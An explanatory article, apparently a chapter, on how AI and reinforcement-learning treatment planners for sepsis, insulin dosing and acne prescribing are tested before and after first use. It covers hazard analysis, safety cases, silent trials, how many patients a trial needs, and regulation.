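- *RxEval* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro overlooked a recorded allergy or failed to adjust a prescription for poor kidney function. They illustrate the errors but do not show how common they are.

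Kousar's group also found that giving the models the drug facts made their answers more accurate overall, but could make them overlook missing information, such as the time of the last dose. Repeating a question to see whether the answer changes is not a reliable check. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer 93.6% of the time, but that answer was correct for only 54.8% of the questions.

Good writing can hide gaps in clinical reasoning. In *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026), three leading models earned nearly full marks for style and following instructions on five difficult cases. But they met only 32% to 42% of the criteria that clinicians considered critical, and they often failed to recognize when a treatment should be withheld. The cases were chosen for their difficulty, and there were only five, so they can't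 establish how often this happens in ordinary care.

Hambrick and colleagues explain that a language model tends to imitate dosing advice in its training text instead of calculating drug levels, unless developers connect it to a dosing calculator or constrain it in some other way. Its explanation may then resemble a pharmacist's reasoning even if the model did not calculate drug levels to choose the dose.

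Some developers deliberately separate choosing the dose from explaining it. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, November 2026) describes a planner with three parts. A language model trained to imitate doctors suggests several combinations of fluid and vasopressor. A numerical model then picks one, mainly by its estimated long-term value. Another language model writes the rationale only after that choice.

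Choosing the dose before writing the rationale prevents a persuasive explanation from changing the dose. It also lets researchers calculate the exact probability of each treatment, which off-policy evaluation requires. But the rationale is not a record of how the dose was chosen. It may mention a trend across the patient's last few readings, while the numerical model that picked the dose uses only the current summary of the patient's condition. A doctor can check whether the trend is real, but confirming it does not show that it influenced the dose.

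*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) describes an insulin controller whose developers trained a language model to copy a reinforcement learner's doses and give reasons for them. They do not treat those reasons as evidence of safety. Separate software with fixed rules checks every dose before the pump acts, using active insulin, how fast glucose is changing and the patient's own limits.

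A developer can test whether a stated reason affects the dose by changing the fact it cites. If the planner recommends more vasopressor because lactate is high, the developer can lower the lactate value, keep everything else the same and run the planner again. If the dose does not change, lactate was probably not the reason.

A planner can pass this test and still recommend a dangerous dose. In the bed example, its explanation might be that the patient needs norepinephrine because the pressure is 53. This would accurately describe how it chose the dose, but a doctor would still need the cuff to find out that the pressure was 75.

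## What testing should come before and during first use?

Testing should start with the tests that put nobody at risk. A tester who thinks of it can check in an afternoon how the system responds to the false reading caused by a lowered bed. Finding out whether nurses on a busy ward would notice that reading takes longer, and finding out whether a treatment planner saves lives may take thousands of patients.

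| Stage | Question | Result that should stop the project | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | How could this planner hurt someone? | A serious hazard with no working safeguard | Hazards that nobody thought of |
| Simulation | Does it cope with faults and extreme cases? | Dangerous doses under plausible conditions | Effects missing from the simulator |
| Past records | Does its advice look better than doctors' choices? | An advantage that disappears at the original timings, or very few matching patients | How patients respond to doses that doctors rarely gave |
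| Bench and animal tests | Do the sensor, software and pump work together in a living body? | A fault that does not trigger the fallback mode in time | How sick people and busy staff behave |
| Silent trial | Does it work on this hospital's live data? | Missing inputs, or advice that reviewers judge dangerous | What the advice does to doctors or patients |
| Supervised use | Can staff use it safely? | A serious harm, or bad advice that staff fail to catch | Rare harms, or whether patients do better than with usual care |
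| Randomised trial | Do patients do better than with usual care? | More deaths or serious harms with the planner | Very rare harms, or results in other hospitals |

A developer should write down numerical values for the results in the third column before each test begins, because a team that has worked on a planner for years can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result.

Some planners don't need every stage. Software that only advises doctors has no pump to test on a bench, and if it recommends familiar drugs at ordinary doses, an animal study would probably add little. Such software needs tests with doctors instead, like the mannequin study in the previous section.

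### Hazards and the safety case

In *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2021), Jia, Lawton and colleagues carried out the first stage for a planner similar to the AI Clinician. Two safety engineers, two machine-learning engineers and an intensive-care consultant mapped every step from screening a patient for sepsis to the nurse adjusting the pump. For each step, they asked what would happen if someone skipped it, or did it unnecessarily, late or wrongly. They identified six hazards for vasopressors: no drug, an unnecessary drug, the wrong drug, the wrong dose, a sudden change of dose, and a delay.

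They did not consider the hazard of starting vasopressors too early, because researchers still disagree about whether early vasopressors help. A team assessing the vasopressin planner from the OVISS study would have to include that hazard, because the planner tended to start vasopressin at lower norepinephrine doses than doctors did.

The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change in dose, including a kinked line, a wrongly prepared syringe, test results from another patient, and a doctor who accepts bad advice. Only five came from the planner's design or training, so better training alone would leave most of the causes in place.

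The results go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and links each of those to evidence. Safety standards in England's National Health Service (NHS) require one for health software, and the British defence, nuclear and railway industries have long used them. The table below shows part of the case that Jia and colleagues made about sudden dose changes. The last column, added here, lists weaknesses.

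| Claim | Evidence | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The planner takes the previous dose into account | Its state includes the latest change in dose | It may have the information and still use it badly |
| Training discourages sudden changes | A penalty applies above 0.75 µg/kg/min | Slightly smaller jumps escape the penalty |
| Sudden changes are about as rare as under doctors | They affect 8% of test patients, against 3% under doctors | 8% is nearly three times 3% |
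| Doctors can judge the advice | A ranking shows which patient data matter most | The ranking concerns whether to give the drug, not how much |

Jia and colleagues accepted the third claim. They required only that sudden changes be "close to clinician practice", which does not rule out changes in 8% of patients. If they had set a limit of "no more than 4% of patients" beforehand, the planner would have failed.

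The problem with the fourth claim is that the ranking can't help a doctor notice a jump from a low vasopressor dose to a high one. The group produced the ranking by training simpler models to predict only whether a patient would get any vasopressor, not how much.

An outsider can find these gaps because the safety case puts each claim next to its evidence. Jia and colleagues worked out the argument for only one hazard and left fluid treatment and the other vasopressor hazards for later. Festor and colleagues, who did similar work on the AI Clinician's four hazards, call their approach "necessary but not sufficient by itself".

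### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the planner runs on live data from patients in the hospital, but the staff treating them never see its advice. This is the first time the planner has to work with only the information it would have in real use. Suppose the laboratory takes 90 minutes to report lactate, but the old records list each result under the time the blood was drawn. A planner trained on those records has learned to use lactate results 90 minutes before they would be available. A silent trial can expose this problem on its first day, along with wrong units and missing readings.

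The trial can also check the planner's forecasts. If the planner predicts a blood pressure of 70 after the dose the doctor actually gave, the developer can compare that with the next measurement. But if the planner recommends 0.3 µg/kg/min, the doctor gives 0.1 and the patient recovers, the trial can't show what would have happened at 0.3.

Disagreement with doctors is hard to interpret for the same reason. Festor and colleagues, who ran the mannequin study, point out that a planner designed to improve on current care will sometimes recommend treatment the clinical team would not have chosen. Such advice may be better than the team's choice, or it may be harmful. Specialists can at least sort the disagreements into reasonable and dangerous ones, preferably without knowing which dose came from the software.

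The AI Clinician reached this stage more than three years after its original paper. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1*, the UK ethics record, dates the committee's favourable opinion to January 2022. The college's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes a first stage with 15 patients in two NHS hospital groups, with the advice hidden from the doctors on duty, and a second stage in which doctors would see it. The study was expected to end in August 2024, according to a copy of the registry entry kept by Syfrah (2022). In October 2023, only one of the two sites was recruiting.

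By then, Imperial College London had registered a follow-up study, *AI Clinician XP2*. According to its registry entry, investigators in the earlier study, XP1, showed batches of patient data to off-duty intensive-care doctors. This let them build the connection to live hospital records and check the planner on current British patients. XP2 was to test feasibility before a large randomised trial by running the AI Clinician in real time on bedside computers in four intensive care units. It would have 64 participants, counting both doctors and patients.

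The study was due to finish in June 2023, but Imperial College London last updated the entry in February 2023, and its status is now "unknown". None of these entries gives results. A group that includes several of the AI Clinician's researchers did publish a pilot study, *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management* (Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues, 2024), on whether intensive-care doctors accept AI advice. Acceptance is worth studying, but doctors could also accept advice from a dangerous planner.

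### The first patients

Few planners get even this far. Of the 50 studies of offline learning that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 relied on past records alone, two used a simulator and three tested their planner in people. Other medical uses of machine learning have also had few rigorous trials. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) cites a count of only 86 randomised evaluations worldwide in real clinical settings up to 2024. According to the review *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, most AI models for intensive care are still in development or validation.

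Only one of the three human studies involved a drug. Another, *Offline Learning of Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation Controllers for Parkinson Disease Treatment* (Gao, Feng and colleagues, 2023), tested learned controllers that adjusted the strength of electrical pulses in the brains of four people with Parkinson's disease. The patients visited a clinic once a month and tried two to four controllers in a day, in sessions of 5 to 20 minutes, while clinical experts watched. They had a session of ordinary constant stimulation between learned controllers. After each visit, the researchers retrained the controllers on the new data and used off-policy evaluation to choose which to try next.

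The learned controllers used 20 to 55% less energy than constant stimulation, and most measures of symptoms showed no significant difference. Gao and colleagues conclude that learned control worked as well as constant stimulation. But the four patients spent a total of only about 15 hours on learned control, and a study that small could easily miss a loss of benefit. The design is still a good model for early supervised use, because a bad setting could last only minutes before someone changed it.

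*Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested an app that adjusts pelvic-floor exercises, fluid intake and bladder training after prostate surgery. The software sent its plan to a clinician for review when its confidence was low or the patient had a complicated illness. Over three months, the median number of daily leaks among 16 men fell from seven to four. The study had no comparison group, and 11 of the men had had surgery only one to three months before it began, when many would have been improving anyway. Fan and colleagues therefore describe the result as exploratory.

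In the third and most relevant study, *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023), Wang, Liu and colleagues developed RL-DITR, a planner that sets insulin doses for hospital patients. They trained it on the records of 12,981 patients in Shanghai. One part of the planner predicts how a patient's glucose will change. The other learns doses by practising on those predictions and by imitating the doctors in the records, which keeps its doses close to those the doctors gave.

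Before the trial, the planner went through three rounds of checking:

- On 40 past patients, three specialists chose reference doses. The planner differed from them by 1.18 units on average, junior doctors by 1.46 and senior doctors by 0.95.
- On cases from a second hospital, specialists compared the planner's doses with those the treating doctors had chosen, without knowing which was which. They preferred the planner's in about 65% of comparisons.
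- On 20 current patients, doctors at the bedside judged 40 of the planner's regimens and used those they approved.

Doses close to a specialist's are reassuring but do not show that patients do better. The trial that followed treated 16 patients for up to five days. A doctor reviewed the AI's insulin doses twice a day and accepted 90.2% of them. Average glucose fell from 200 mg/dL on the first day to 155 on the last, and the share of time glucose was between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 70 hardly changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had severe low glucose, or high glucose with ketosis (a build-up of acids in the blood).

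These are good results, but the trial had no comparison group, and doctors adjusting insulin would also have lowered glucose over five days. Wang and colleagues had estimated, when deciding how many patients to recruit, that glucose would fall by 45 mg/dL under doctors' usual adjustments, and it fell by the same amount with the planner. The planner may therefore have saved doctors time, but the trial gives no reason to think it controlled glucose better than they would have.

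The patients were also easier to treat than many, because they ate standard meals at regular times, had no planned exercise and were not about to have surgery. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a later randomised trial that did have a comparison group. Among 149 hospital patients, glucose control with a related AI system was no worse than with experienced doctors.

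When doctors first see a planner's advice about real patients, it helps to know whether the advice changes their minds. Jia and colleagues suggest that the doctor first records a dose, then sees the planner's dose, then makes the final decision. If a doctor moves from 0.1 to 0.3 µg/kg/min after seeing a recommendation of 0.35, the record shows the planner's influence. Recording the initial dose takes extra time, so Jia and colleagues would drop that step once the planner is trusted enough.

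### How many patients are enough?

Sixteen patients without a severe episode tell us little about rare harm. If every patient runs the same risk p, the chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on the risk:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Patients treated, none harmed | Upper 95% bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
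| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The RL-DITR trial does not rule out severe low glucose in one patient in six. The true rate is probably much lower, but other evidence would have to show that.

Even a study of 300 patients can include too few of the people most at risk. If only 15 have kidney failure, the upper bound on the harm rate for kidney patients is 18%. Counting doses instead of patients makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If each of the 300 patients gets 30 doses, the 9,000 doses are not independent tests, because a planner that misestimates a patient's kidney function will probably do so every time. The calculation also assumes that staff recognise the harm and that it appears before the study ends. In NICE-SUGAR, the trial of tight glucose control, the extra deaths became clear only at 90 days.

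Deaths in intensive care are harder still to attribute, because many patients die whatever the treatment. Detecting a change in the death rate requires a comparison group and far more patients. The AI Clinician's team estimated from past records that the system could cut sepsis deaths by 10%. If 25% of patients die with usual care, that would lower the death rate to 22.5%. A trial would need about 9,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

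Patients in the two groups may also share doctors. A doctor who has seen the planner reduce fluid for one patient may start giving less to everyone, which would hide the planner's effect. Jia and colleagues cite researchers who doubt that randomised trials are practical for this kind of software, because staff would have to follow two workflows at once. Those researchers suggest other designs, such as comparing patients treated before the software arrives with those treated after. But death rates also change because of new staff, new infections and new drugs, so a before-and-after comparison can easily mislead.

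Assigning whole intensive care units at random would be better, although it requires more patients. Patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so each adds less information. If each unit contributes 200 patients and 1% of the variation in outcomes lies between units, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 199 × 0.01, or about three. The sepsis trial would then need about 27,000 patients.

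Few developers can pay for such a trial. A hospital group or public funder could, and if nobody does, claims that a sepsis planner saves lives will remain estimates. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends prospective studies with safety-focused outcomes before any planner guides treatment, including in such a trial.

### Why automated insulin delivery got further

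Automated insulin delivery has progressed from simulation to randomised trials and everyday use. In 2008, FDA allowed the first human study based on the UVA/Padova simulator. Researchers then tested such systems under close supervision before letting people use them at home. Bergenstal, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *Safety of a Hybrid Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System in Patients With Type 1 Diabetes*, followed 124 people for about three months on a pump that adjusted background insulin automatically. Nobody had severe low glucose or ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of ketones in the blood) in 12,389 patient-days, and FDA approved the pump that year.

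That is about 34 years of use. By the rule above, the true rate could still be as high as nine severe events a year per 100 users. Today's low rate is better established because many more people have since used these pumps.

In 2019, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues published a randomised trial of a different system, *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*. They assigned 168 people to automated delivery or to a glucose sensor with an ordinary pump. Time in range rose from 61% to 71% with automated delivery and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. No one in either group had severe low glucose. One person on automated delivery developed ketoacidosis after the infusion set failed. Claude failed to handle the same kind of fault in the simulated leaking-pump test.

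The algorithms in these trials were conventional controllers. *Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas* (Kovatchev, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a neural network trained to copy an existing model predictive controller. Fifteen people with type 1 diabetes used the network and the original controller for 20 hours each, in random order, while staying in a hotel. Time in range was 86% with the network and 87% with the original, and there were no serious adverse events. Given the same inputs, the two controllers' insulin rates differed by an average of only 0.031 units per hour.

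The trial shows that, at least for a day, a neural network can safely replace a controller that people already understand. It does not show that a planner can safely find a new policy. Copying the controller made the network much easier to check, because the developers could compare every dose with one from the original. Developers of a sepsis planner cannot make this comparison, because no one knows the right dose.

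Insulin dosing was an easier problem in other ways. A sensor measures glucose every few minutes and most of a dose's effect appears within hours, so researchers can observe many cycles of dose and response in each person in a few days. Each person can also try two controllers in turn, which keeps most differences between patients from affecting the comparison. This isn't possible with septic shock, because a patient can't go through the same episode again under another policy.

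DCCT had already shown that lowering glucose protects people with type 1 diabetes, so a small trial could reasonably measure benefit by time in range. Sepsis has no short-term measure that is as trusted. An insulin pump also has a safer fallback than a vasopressor pump.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Doctors can supervise an AI system less closely as experience with it grows. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

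Even if the physician finds nothing wrong in the first 100, the error rate could still be 3%. At that rate, 12 of the next 400 patients would get a wrong prescription before anyone reviewed it. With acne creams, most mistakes would probably cause irritation or a few wasted weeks, so this seems a reasonable risk.

Checking a weekly sample finds common errors but often misses rare ones. If the physician checks 20 prescriptions a week and one in 200 is wrong, the chance of finding an error in a given week is about 10%. The same schedule would be reckless for riskier drugs such as vasopressors, for which each reduction in checking should depend on the errors found so far as well as the number of patients treated.

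### What the law requires

In the EU, software that guides treatment is generally a medical device and must already meet device safety rules. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, will add duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, a group that included medical devices under the original Act.

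US rules depend on what the software does with its answer. A controller that sets an insulin pump's rate is a medical device, and its maker needs FDA authorisation before selling it. Software that only advises health professionals can fall outside device regulation under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To be exempt, it must not analyse medical images or signals, and the professional must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently instead of relying mainly on the recommendation itself.

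In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on *Clinical Decision Support Software* and became more lenient towards some programs that give a single recommendation. A sepsis planner would still have trouble qualifying for this leniency, because it may use a stream of monitor readings and a doctor with a patient in shock has little time to check an estimate learned from thousands of records. A wrong dose is equally harmful whether or not the software counts as a device, so a developer whose software does qualify should still run the tests.

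### After an update or a move

Test results apply to one version of a planner in one setting. When something changes, the developer has to decide which tests to repeat.

| Change | Tests to repeat first |
|---|---|
| Retraining on new data | Simulation, past records, every case that an earlier version failed, silent trial |
| New reward or dose limit | Hazard analysis, simulation, supervised use |
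| New sensor or pump | Bench tests, including faults and the fallback mode |
| New screen or explanation | Tests with doctors, using safe and unsafe advice |
| New hospital | Checks of units and time stamps, silent trial, supervised use |
| New kind of patient | Hazard analysis, evidence for the target, every later stage |

After retraining, the developer should run the old and new versions on the same past patients and have doctors review the cases where the doses differ most. Comparing average performance is not enough, because the average can improve while a small group does much worse. For example, suppose an update lowers time in range from 70% to 50% for the 5% of patients who have kidney failure, but raises it from 70% to about 73% for everyone else. The overall average would still rise from 70% to 72%.

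Only part of the earlier safety evidence applies to an updated version. If 300 patients came to no harm with the old version and the new one changes the doses for 30 of them, the other 270 still support its safety. New safety evidence is needed for patients whose doses change.

A developer can agree on some updates with FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which lists the intended changes, the tests each must pass and the possible effects on safety. If FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Such a plan works well for routine retraining with clear pass marks, but it should not cover a new reward, because that changes what the planner optimizes for.

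A new hospital can require as much testing as a new version. The developers of RL-DITR trained it on data from hospital patients who ate standard meals, about 92% of them Han Chinese, and excluded people taking steroids. Wang and colleagues tried it on the records of 27 outpatients and found it could still produce recommendations. Before outpatients use it, someone would have to test it on people who skip meals, exercise and measure their glucose less often.

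Conditions can also change when the planner has not been updated or moved. A laboratory may replace its lactate test, or doctors may start giving less fluid after a new trial. The hospital should therefore keep comparing the planner's forecasts with the next readings, and return the planner to silent running if the errors exceed a limit set before first use. The hospital should also record which treatments followed the planner's advice. Otherwise, the next version will learn from those doses as if doctors had chosen them independently.
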